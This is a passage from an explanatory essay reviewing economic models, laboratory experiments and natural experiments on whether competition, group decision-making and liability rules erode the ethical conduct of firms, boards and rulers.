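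The economist Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about the short run. He assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, meaning that firm owners value it and buy more of it when they are richer. Competition can then spread unethical conduct even if owners are not unusually greedy. When one factory employs children, its costs fall and it can cut its prices. Other factories then earn less, and owners who would prefer to employ only adults become less willing to pay the extra cost. Those with no profits to spare must hire children or close. Similarly, an importer who bribes customs officers to reduce his duties can undersell an honest one.

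Shleifer infers that moral appeals work best on firms with money to spare. Protesters may persuade Nike to stop using child labour, because its brand earns it extra profit, but a small subcontractor that did the same might not survive. He also expects regulation to have limited success, especially where the state is weak. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer. Richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement, and he thinks their ideas of what is ethical also improve.

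The two models disagree partly because Hart and Zingales keep λ fixed, while Shleifer's owners care less about ethics as their incomes fall. Which is more realistic probably depends on who owns the firm. A person with shares in five hundred companies loses little when one of them has a bad year, so her values should not change much. Someone who lives off a single factory may care less about ethics after a bad year. Both models can also be right about the same industry. If scrupulous shareholders close their company and dirtier rivals take over its customers, the industry becomes dirtier even though competition made those shareholders more willing to vote for clean production.

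Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, found that in a broad class of markets where firms can attract customers by acting less ethically, the strength of competition doesn't affect how ethically they act. When competition grows, customers switch more readily, so firms are more tempted to act unethically. But competition also lowers prices, so each extra customer brings in less profit. In their model the two effects cancel exactly, provided that firms can set their own prices and judge their conduct by its consequences.

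The result does not hold when prices are fixed. If a doctor earns a set fee per patient and patients want antibiotics they don't need, a competing practice nearby gives the doctor more reason to prescribe them. But if customers prefer ethical suppliers, more competition under fixed prices improves conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that intense competition can lead non-profits and unusually ethical firms to behave no better than the least ethical for-profit firm.

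Shleifer, Dewatripont and Tirole, like Hart and Zingales, assume that people care to some degree about the harm their firms do. They model whether that care survives in a market, but don't measure how much real owners care. Natural experiments are better evidence of which effect is larger in practice.

### When breaking the law pays

Friedman expected companies to obey the law even when they could profit by breaking it. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Becker (1974), instead assumes that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from other uses of her time and money. In this model, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

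Applied to a company that cares only about its average profit, this means that it complies when

*q* × *F* > *s*,

where *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *s* is what the company would save by breaking the rule. This is the earlier condition for fitting a machine guard, *v* + *p* > *c*, with *v* set to zero.

Suppose a company would save 10 by ignoring a safety rule, with a 20% chance of a fine of 100. The expected fine is 20, so the company complies. But if everything it owns is worth only 30, it can't pay more than 30. The expected fine falls to 6, and the company breaks the rule. Raising the fine to 1,000 would not change its decision. To make it comply, the government would have to raise the chance of a penalty above one in three, or allow only companies with assets of more than 50 to do the work.

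Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person is judgment proof if she cannot pay the full amount a court might order. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company could never lose more than $100 million. Limited liability makes the problem worse because it also protects the shareholders' own wealth.

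The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it was not careful enough. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking proper care frees them from liability, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. A company with very few assets will be careless under either rule.

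Insurance could cover harm that a company can't afford to pay for, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 claim would spend 70% of the premium on losses she would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such requirements may keep some poorer firms out of useful work. Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful if the insurer can't see what they are doing. An insurer can easily check that a power plant has a safety device, but it is harder to check how well the plant trains its operators.

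The calculation assumes that the company has no concern for its workers, so it can't prove that companies have none. As with the machine guard, concern changes the decision only when the expected penalty is less than the cost of complying, which can happen when a company has limited assets. If compliance costs 10 and the expected fine falls to 6, an amoral company doesn't comply, but a company that would give up 5 purely for its workers' sake still does, because 5 + 6 exceeds 10.

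### Rulers who need only a few supporters

Governments make the laws that companies respond to, so it matters whether anyone in government has a reason to protect people. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built a model that explains good government by rulers' wish to stay in office. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2000) describes the two main groups in the model. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, most adults belong to the selectorate and the winning coalition is large, while a military ruler may need the support of only a few dozen officers.

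A ruler can keep the coalition loyal with private rewards, such as cash, government contracts or opportunities to take bribes. Or she can provide public goods, which benefit everyone, such as fair courts and good roads. In a simplified version of the model, she has a budget of 100, which she can either divide equally among the coalition or spend on a public good worth 1 to every citizen. Each of the *W* coalition members gets 100/*W* from private rewards or 1 from the public good, so she provides the public good only if *W* is greater than 100.

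Suppose a ruler can either divide 100 among her supporters or build a road worth 1 to each person in the country. With ten supporters, she can give each of them 10, so none of them wants the road. With a thousand, she could give each only 0.1, so she builds it. The size of the population doesn't affect her choice. In a country of a million people, a ruler with 50 supporters would hand out the 100 rather than build a road worth a million in total. In a democracy, people who voted for the loser benefit from good policy because the ruler can't easily provide it to her own voters alone.

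The size of the selectorate also matters. If a ruler needs 50 supporters from a selectorate of 100, and the next ruler would pick 50 at random, a supporter who defects has a one in two chance of being picked. In a selectorate of 10,000, the chance is one in 200. Supporters then stay loyal for much smaller rewards because defecting is so risky, and the ruler can keep the rest of the money.

Citizens outside the coalition have some influence if they can revolt. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) extends the model to rulers who fear a revolution. Such a ruler may provide more public goods to calm people down, or may restrict those that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

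Bueno de Mesquita says he starts from the premise that leaders want to stay in power and promote the nation's welfare only if it helps them do so. Because the model assumes that rulers are indifferent, it can't show that they are, but it can show why a caring ruler might not last. Suppose a ruler with 50 supporters spends her budget of 100 on the public good because she wants to help everybody. Each supporter gets 1. A rival promises them 2 each in cash, and they switch sides. After a few changes of ruler, the people in power will behave as if they did not care, regardless of how most politicians feel.

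A hostile takeover removes a clean company in a similar way. In both cases outsiders end the organisation's good conduct by offering its supporters or owners more money, and the original leader's kindness makes little difference. So kindness has the best chance where a leader has more than she needs to keep her position. In the coalition model, a ruler with loyal, cheap supporters has money left over, which she could spend on a palace or on hospitals. Comparisons of governments can test the model's predictions about coalition size, but they provide little evidence about intrinsic concern unless they include rulers with money to spare.

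### Olson's settled bandit

The economist Mancur Olson asked why a ruler who answers to nobody would provide any public goods. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) recalls a monarchist in a poor Italian village who said that a king owns his country and fixes what is wrong with it, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring. Olson found a partial answer in 1920s China, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also fought off other bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to bandits who robbed them and left.

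A roving bandit takes everything he can, because whatever he leaves behind will go to somebody else. People then have little reason to grow or make anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce. He has a reason to forbid murder, because it leaves him fewer people to tax, and to pay for peace and other public goods if they raise people's incomes enough.

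How much a ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of the gains. Suppose he takes one-third of all income in tax, and a dam would cost him 10 and raise the country's income by 25. His share of the increase is about 8, so he doesn't build it, although his subjects would be much better off. He would build it only if it raised income by more than 30.

Olson argues that democracies do better than dictatorships even if their politicians are just as selfish. A ruling majority gains from taxes, but its members also earn a living in the same economy. If they controlled the same one-third of income in tax and earned 60% of the rest, they would get about 73% of any increase in income. Their share of the gain from the dam would be about 18, so they would build it. Because its members also earn income, a majority has less to gain than a dictator from taxes so high that they discourage work.

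The settled bandit's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose an ox is worth 100 and brings in 5 a year in tax. He gains more by taxing it if he expects to rule for thirty years, but more by seizing it now if he expects to fall within ten. However, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power.

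Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than a wolf hunting elk. This kind of protection is limited, because a rancher looks after an animal only as long as it is worth more to him alive. Similarly, Olson's ruler has no direct reason to protect someone who is too old or ill to work and will never pay tax again, although he may hesitate to abandon her if her relatives would then work less or rebel.

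Olson assumes that dictators and democrats alike are self-interested, so he can't show that either group lacks other motives. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson's bandit behaves much like a profit-maximising business, whereas Stalin and Mao did not. Olson himself wrote that most of the damage autocrats do comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler who wanted only tax revenue would try to keep his subjects alive and working, but one who is indifferent to them and wants to conquer his neighbours or remake society may sacrifice them even when it makes him poorer.

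## Experiments with people in groups, boardrooms and markets

Experiments can measure how much people care about strangers, rather than assuming it as economic models do. Researchers have offered people a choice between money for themselves and sparing someone else harm, and compared the choices of people who decided alone with those of people who decided in a group or a market.

### Directors who kept selling a dangerous drug

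In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) had groups of seven play the directors of Upjohn, an American drug company that sold an antibiotic called Panalba. The case was real, but Armstrong invented some details, including the accounts. Players read that scientists blamed the drug for 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and that competitors sold equally effective drugs at about the same price without serious side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration planned to ban Panalba. Players also read that bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt the company's other products, so the ban was the only serious outside pressure.

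The directors had 45 minutes to choose one of five options. These ranged from recalling the drug at once to continuing to sell it and using the courts and political contacts to stop the ban, as the real Upjohn had done. The players were students and managers on courses in ten countries, and none had heard of Panalba.

Armstrong gave 57 groups no guidance about whom a board should serve. He told some other groups that the board had resolved in 1950 to represent the shareholders by maximising profit, and others that it had resolved to consider everyone who contributed to the firm, including customers and employees. In a fourth version, representatives of the employees, customers, suppliers and local community took four of the seven seats.

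| The board's duty | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose something in between | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| To shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| To everyone who contributes | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Other groups have seats | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling directors to serve the shareholders made almost no difference, probably because most players already assumed this was a director's job. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 players beforehand how they would act as managers, 76% said they would take all the groups into account.

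The wider duty cut the share of boards that fought the ban by more than fifty percentage points. This supports Bakan's view that a company's mandate explains much of its conduct, whatever its directors are like, and the philosophers' view that a company with different rules could protect people. But 88% of the boards that had resolved to consider customers still allowed some further sales of a drug that was killing customers.

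Boards with the wider duty also saw estimates of what each option would cost shareholders, employees and customers. A recall would cost shareholders $16 million more than fighting the ban, but would spare customers death and illness valued at $33.8 million. Leaving aside the small effect on employees, a board would prefer the recall if it gave customers' losses about half the weight of shareholders' losses. Armstrong showed the same figures to some of the boards with no stated duty, and they behaved no better than the other boards with no stated duty. The figures seem to have influenced only directors who thought they were responsible for customers.

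The experiment is weaker evidence that boards behave worse than individuals. Armstrong's only comparison was a questionnaire, in which 71 people read about the case and Upjohn's decision to fight. 97% called the decision irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman. But they were judging someone else's decision, without playing a role or having to persuade colleagues.

People are also bad at predicting how they would behave. In a hospital experiment that Armstrong describes, a doctor they didn't know telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the labelled dose of an unauthorised medicine, which was actually a placebo. 95% of them gave it. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 94% said they would refuse. So people deciding about Panalba alone would probably have fought the ban more often than they said in the questionnaire.

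The role descriptions also pushed the ordinary boards towards fighting the ban. Three of the seven directors started out in favour of the drug, and the president's description mentioned a friendly judge who might block the ban. In the version with seats for other groups, the customers' representative knew that the press would report her decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from outside pressure. No real patients or profits were at stake in any version.

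Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Armstrong also reviews, better compare people in a role with people choosing for themselves. Participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. When an experimenter told them to keep raising the voltage, about two-thirds carried on even though they could hear the man cry out. Few gave severe shocks when they could choose the voltage themselves. Even under orders, about two-thirds stopped when the man was in the same room, but most directors never meet the people their decisions hurt.

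### Groups that play against each other

Psychologists have often compared groups with individuals in games where both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to compete. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both compete. If only one competes, she gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by competing, whatever the other does.

Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues combined 130 comparisons from situations of this kind in their 2003 review, *Beyond the Group Mind*. They found that groups playing against groups were generally more competitive than individuals playing against individuals. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed. In the example, fear is worrying about getting nothing after trusting the other side, and greed is wanting $4 instead of $3.

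Only greed resembles indifference, because a group that competes out of fear might gladly treat its opponents well if it trusted them. The comparison also changes both sides at once, from individuals to groups, so some of the extra competition may come from people expecting worse treatment from a group than from a person. Because the opponents could retaliate, the finding is more relevant to how companies treat rivals, or states treat other states, than to how either treats someone with no power over it.

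### When nobody's choice is decisive

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) came closer to a test without outside pressure. The researchers offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Participants collected their pay in sealed envelopes, and neither the other participants nor the staff who handed out the envelopes knew what anyone had earned. The mice were left over from animal research and laboratories would normally have killed them, so the experiment saved many, but participants learned this only afterwards.

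Of the 124 people who decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. They chose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. Anyone who chose the money kept €10, but if even one member did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and the mice died in every group.

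A member who refused the €10 saved the mice only if the other seven refused too. Suppose she would give up €70 to save eight mice, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the others will all refuse. Refusing is then worth €7 to her on average, which is less than €10, so she takes the money. If she thought the chance was 50%, refusing would be worth €35, so she would refuse.

Participants took the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. Falk and colleagues estimated from these choices and beliefs that the average participant valued the lives of eight mice at about €71, yet the groups killed all eight for €10 to each person who took the money. A shareholder is in the same position when she sells to a polluter because her few shares will not decide the outcome.

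Someone who takes the money because the mice will die anyway may still care about them. About 18% of the participants who saw no chance that their choice would matter still turned the money down on principle. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison over the collapse of the energy company Enron, later described the same temptation. He said that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

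Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people feeling less responsible for a decision when many others share it. In the best-known experiments on it, bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when other people were present. A bystander who steps in still helps the victim, but in the mouse experiment one person's decent choice usually achieved nothing. Falk and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about whether their choice would make a difference, rather than how responsible they felt.

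The deaths of all the mice reflect the decision rule more than the people, because one member taking the money was enough to kill a group's mice. If 46% of people take the money when alone, the chance that nobody in a group of eight will take it is 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%. Nearly every group would therefore have killed its mice even if joining a group had changed nobody's behaviour. If the mice had died only when all eight members chose the money, people choosing as they did alone would have killed them in about 0.2% of groups. A factory where any worried employee can stop a shipment may therefore treat its customers far better than one where any employee can send it out, even with the same staff.

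The gap of about 13 percentage points between people alone and people in groups may understate the effect of being in a group, because a person alone decided about one mouse, while a group's choices put eight at risk. Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9% of people would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone, which would make the gap about 50 points. But nobody in the experiment faced that choice, and the estimate depends on their statistical model.

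In a repeat of the test, 481 other people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% took the €10, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. Every group lost its donation. When participants chose again after hearing this, the share taking the €10 rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and barely changed among people deciding alone.

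In a third version, group members chose one after another and could see how many earlier members had taken the money. Those who chose first behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43% of them took the €10. Once one person had taken it, almost everyone after them did too. In the second round, 77% of those who chose first took the money, many of them after seeing their earlier sacrifice wasted. This suggests that a decent employee may behave worse over time if she expects her colleagues to undo whatever good she does.

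### Hiring someone else to be selfish

Members of an organisation can also pass an unpleasant decision to somebody else. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

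An employer can tell herself that she did not choose the selfish split, and her agent can tell himself that he was only serving her. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish acts. Agents who hope to be hired again also have a reason to share little. So the recipients' losses may come partly from this pressure on agents to treat them badly, and not only from a weaker sense of responsibility.

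Szymczak (2026) tested the opposite worry, which Friedman shared, that managers left to themselves will give the owners' money to good causes. Agents in the experiment earned a fixed wage and decided how hard to work and how much to give to, or take from, a third party. Their contracts set targets that nobody could enforce. On average the agents took money from the third party, and those with more generous personalities gave no more than the others. The contract terms still influenced what agents did. Like the players in the Panalba exercise, they seem to have taken their idea of proper conduct from the job description.

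### Trading away a mouse's life

The best-known experiment on markets is *Morals and Markets* by Falk and Szech (2013), who also used mice. A "buyer" and a "seller" bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, both got their money and a mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once, as did about 76% of sellers in a larger market with several buyers and sellers. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took €10. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. The people who decided alone apparently also served as the comparison for the groups of eight, so the two results are not fully independent.

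Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that the traders had ten chances to take the money, whereas people deciding alone had one. They ran a new experiment in Zurich with up to 20 Swiss francs at stake. Anyone who took money prevented a donation of 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, two people bargained over the 20 francs. In the others, one person decided which splits to accept for herself and a silent partner. Each version ran for one round or ten. The table gives the percentage of people willing to take 10 francs or less at least once.

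| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one person in one round with two people over ten rounds gives almost the same gap that Falk and Szech found. But when the number of rounds was the same, bargaining made no difference in one round and a statistically insignificant difference of five points over ten. The participants understood the morals of the choice. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most of their peers would judge someone who took 20 francs instead of letting the donation go ahead, and all but one expected disapproval.

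Repetition may have increased selfishness less than the table suggests, because one selfish choice in ten rounds was enough for someone to be counted as selfish. The percentage of people willing to take 10 francs or less was fairly stable from round to round. When Bartling and colleagues classified people by their typical choice over the ten rounds instead of their most selfish one, about 57% counted as selfish with or without bargaining, still more than the roughly 41% in a single round. This may be because people feel entitled to a selfish choice after a generous one, or plan to make up for a selfish one later.

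Bargaining between two people over a fixed sum also leaves out much of what happens in a market, since neither can offer a less harmful product or take customers from a rival. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) tested a more realistic market. Sellers could make a product cheaply at a third party's expense, or spend more to avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers chose the harmless product round after round, and it sold at a higher price. This generally held even when the researchers increased competition among sellers.

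Consumers in the study's markets showed less concern for third parties than people who made a comparable choice individually. Harmful production was also more common when the researchers ran the market in China than in Switzerland, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern outside it. So the market weakened people's concern without removing it, by an amount that depended on where the experiment took place. The Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank that favours free markets, therefore went too far when it titled its blog post about the study *Markets make us better people*.

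A single experiment is a poor guide because small changes in design can alter the result. Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to propose tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally (*Competition and Moral Behavior*, 2023). They ran 45 of the designs online with more than 18,000 participants. The pooled results showed a small harmful effect of competition on moral behavior, which varied considerably between designs.

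Shleifer worried about factory owners who cut corners because they would otherwise go out of business. None of these market experiments tests that pressure, because a student who turns down 10 francs still keeps her attendance fee. The experiments tell us less about what traders do when behaving decently would ruin their business than about whether trading makes people more callous.

### How much the group adds

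Most people in these experiments showed some intrinsic concern. When they decided alone and in private, more than half gave up €10 for a mouse or for children they would never meet. But a large minority took the money, and such people also account for most of the selfishness in the groups. Dividing the share who took the money alone by the share who took it in groups suggests that about four-fifths of the takers in the mouse experiment, and two-thirds in the first round of the charity experiment, would have taken it alone. Being in a group led the rest to take it. If the estimate for eight mice is right, though, the effect of being in a group was much larger.

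Bargaining added little or nothing to this in Zurich, and competition added a little on average across the 45 designs. The largest differences came from what people thought their role required of them, as with the orders in Milgram's experiments and the duties of the Panalba directors. Such roles are more characteristic of organisations than of groups in general, and people can change them.

The laboratory groups differ from real organisations in ways that could make these figures too high or too low. Ten euros is a small temptation, and a cancelled donation is a mild harm compared with a poisoned river. The groups of eight were strangers who could not talk to each other or agree on a rule. They had no shared aims, so they were not group agents in List's sense. Their choices show how people behave inside a group, but not whether an organisation can have concern of its own. The Panalba boards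 could discuss their decision and act on a policy, but they met for only 45 minutes and faced no real consequences.

Real employees may also lose a promotion if they object to a dangerous product, which could make a company behave worse than any of these groups. But professional pride, a trusted safety officer or years of dealing with the same customers could make it behave better. The experiments give only a hint about the effect of working life. In the Panalba groups with no stated duty, 73% of the older managers' boards fought the ban, compared with 81% of the younger students' boards, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

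## Natural experiments with companies

Courts, regulators and new owners sometimes create natural experiments by changing the pressure on some companies but not others. These companies had far more at stake than the ten euros offered in the laboratory, and the people they could hurt were their own workers, patients and neighbours.

### A ruling that shielded parent companies

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, requires the owners and operators of a toxic site to pay to clean it up, even after it has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, enough to bankrupt many firms. If the bankrupt firm is a subsidiary of another company, the government may try to make the parent company pay. Until 1998, its chances of success depended on where the plant was. Appeals courts covering about half of all plants held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some regions if it merely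 had the power to. The other courts held parents liable only in unusual cases such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that ordinary control of a subsidiary was not enough to make a parent liable anywhere in the country.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants with the same parent, some where the ruling newly protected the parent and others where the parent was already protected. They used the amounts of toxic chemicals that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003. Over the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants put 5–9% more pollution into the ground, relative to the others. The increase was about 17% among plants with publicly traded parents. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals.

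Several details suggest that liability was the cause. Plants without a parent company, for which the ruling changed nothing, did not pollute more. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor payment records, which were the least likely to be able to pay for a clean-up themselves, as Shavell's analysis of companies that cannot pay their debts would predict. Akey and Appel also found that the plants did not produce more or hire more people, but made at least 15% fewer changes to equipment and production processes that would have reduced pollution.

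The main doubt is that something else might have happened in the same places at the same time, because the ruling affected whole regions and there were only eleven of them. Akey and Appel got similar results when they left out any one region, and when they compared only neighbouring states on either side of the legal divide. But they measured pounds of chemicals rather than illness, so their results show that companies exposed people to more risk, but not how many people were hurt.

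A later ruling had the opposite effect. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a 2008 decision that made it harder for firms to escape some clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Lenders to firms at risk of bankruptcy stood to lose more money, so they had a reason to press for less pollution. Emissions fell at the firms exposed to the decision. It is unlikely that unrelated events pushed pollution up after one ruling and down after the other.

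### Inspections and bad publicity

Inspectors can find a danger before it hurts anyone, but their effect is hard to measure. They often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a better comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and parts of the state. Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, under the same title, reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted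 at least five years. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The comparison was not fully random, because the researchers did not have the list the regulator drew the firms from and had to pick the comparison group themselves. That group may have included firms that the regulator chose but its inspectors skipped. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate.

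The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces and that an inspection reduced serious injuries by only about 4% over roughly four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The 4% estimate doesn't adjust for the roughly one quarter of workplaces that lost the lottery but were also inspected within three years. The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), put the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection.

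Levine estimated that each California inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, mostly by avoiding indirect costs such as lost production. If so, many of the firms had been losing money by letting workers get hurt, and a company that cared only about profit would have fixed the problem without waiting for an inspector. The ferry company that let its ships sail with open doors made a similar mistake. Levine's estimate is rough, because it relies on a survey in which executives guessed at the indirect costs. It still suggests that inspectors helped partly by pointing out dangers that managers had overlooked, as well as by threatening fines.

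Publicity can affect far more workplaces than an inspector can visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Using this cutoff, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that other employers obeyed the safety rules substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

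OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it inspects. Johnson deals with this problem in an appendix, and the fall in injuries makes it less likely that only the inspectors' records improved.

His evidence suggests that the employers feared costly reactions from their own workers. The American Economic Association warned in its article on the study that press releases may work less well as unions and local newspapers decline. So bad publicity puts pressure on a company only if someone who can hurt the company hears about it.

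Most research on inspections concerns injuries, which people notice at once and can easily trace to an employer. The *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* covers 31 European and North American publications, and very few of them measured other effects on health, such as sick leave. Researchers know much less about whether inspections prevent diseases that take decades to appear.

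### Nursing homes under new owners

A change of owner can increase the pressure to make money while the law and the customers stay the same. Private equity firms buy businesses with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to patients when these firms bought American nursing homes.

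The homes that private equity firms bought attracted healthier patients, so comparing death rates alone would have made the firms look too good. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each home before and after its sale, and also used the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill they are. Differences in death rates linked to distance are thus more likely to come from the care than from how ill the patients were.

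They found that private equity ownership raised deaths by 11%. The homes also had fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or an estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

The result holds only if distance affects survival solely through the choice of home. If private equity firms tended to buy homes in places where older people's health was getting worse for other reasons, the estimate would be too high. Comparing each home with its own past reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

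The profit motive alone can't explain the extra deaths, because most American nursing homes are run for profit. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers could compare private equity homes with other for-profit homes. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that nursing homes have little financial incentive to provide better care or even to keep patients alive, especially when they focus on short-term results. Yet fewer patients died under the previous owners, who had the same regulators and the same kind of patients. Those owners may have cared more about the patients, or they may just have been less skilled at cutting costs.

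### When competition helps and when it hurts

Shleifer expected competition to spread unethical conduct, at least in the short run, while Hart and Zingales described cases where competition makes shareholders more willing to vote for clean production. Two large studies of real markets had opposite results because the markets differed.

In the first market, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The paper interprets the higher pass rates as illegal leniency.

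A high pass rate could also mean that the cars are cleaner, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few. But there is separate evidence that testers manipulate results. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars that the stricter limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately.

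In the second market, English hospitals compete for patients. A 2006 reform required the National Health Service to offer patients a choice of five hospitals (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). Patients also received information about quality and waiting times, and the government set the prices, which hospitals and local health authorities had previously negotiated. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) uses records from 162 hospitals to compare areas where several hospitals could realistically compete to areas where few could. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

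A commentator for the Health Foundation, a British charity, objected that the study had to rely on routine hospital records, which may not identify heart attacks reliably or fully capture how ill each hospital's patients were. He thought competition might have a small benefit at best, and that the study's title claimed too much. Most of the hospitals were also public bodies without shareholders, so the study is better evidence about how organisations respond to competition than about companies in particular.

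Drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test, and they know straight away whether a garage has passed them. Patients want to survive, and the reform gave them information about hospitals and the freedom to go elsewhere. Competition made both garages and hospitals more eager to please the people choosing between them. This saved lives in hospitals, where the patients choosing were also the people at risk, but it increased pollution from cars, because people other than the drivers breathe most of the fumes.

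Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this pattern when firms can't compete freely on price, and the government fixed hospital prices. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* also argues that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal favours where price competition is restricted.

Customers must also be able to judge what they are buying. A nursing home patient wants to live as much as a hospital patient does, but can't easily tell in advance whether there will be enough nurses at night. Carmakers can cheat without their customers knowing, as Volkswagen did when it fitted its cars with devices that detected a laboratory test and changed how the engine ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating on emissions where carmakers faced fiercer competition.

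### Why less pressure is not the same as none

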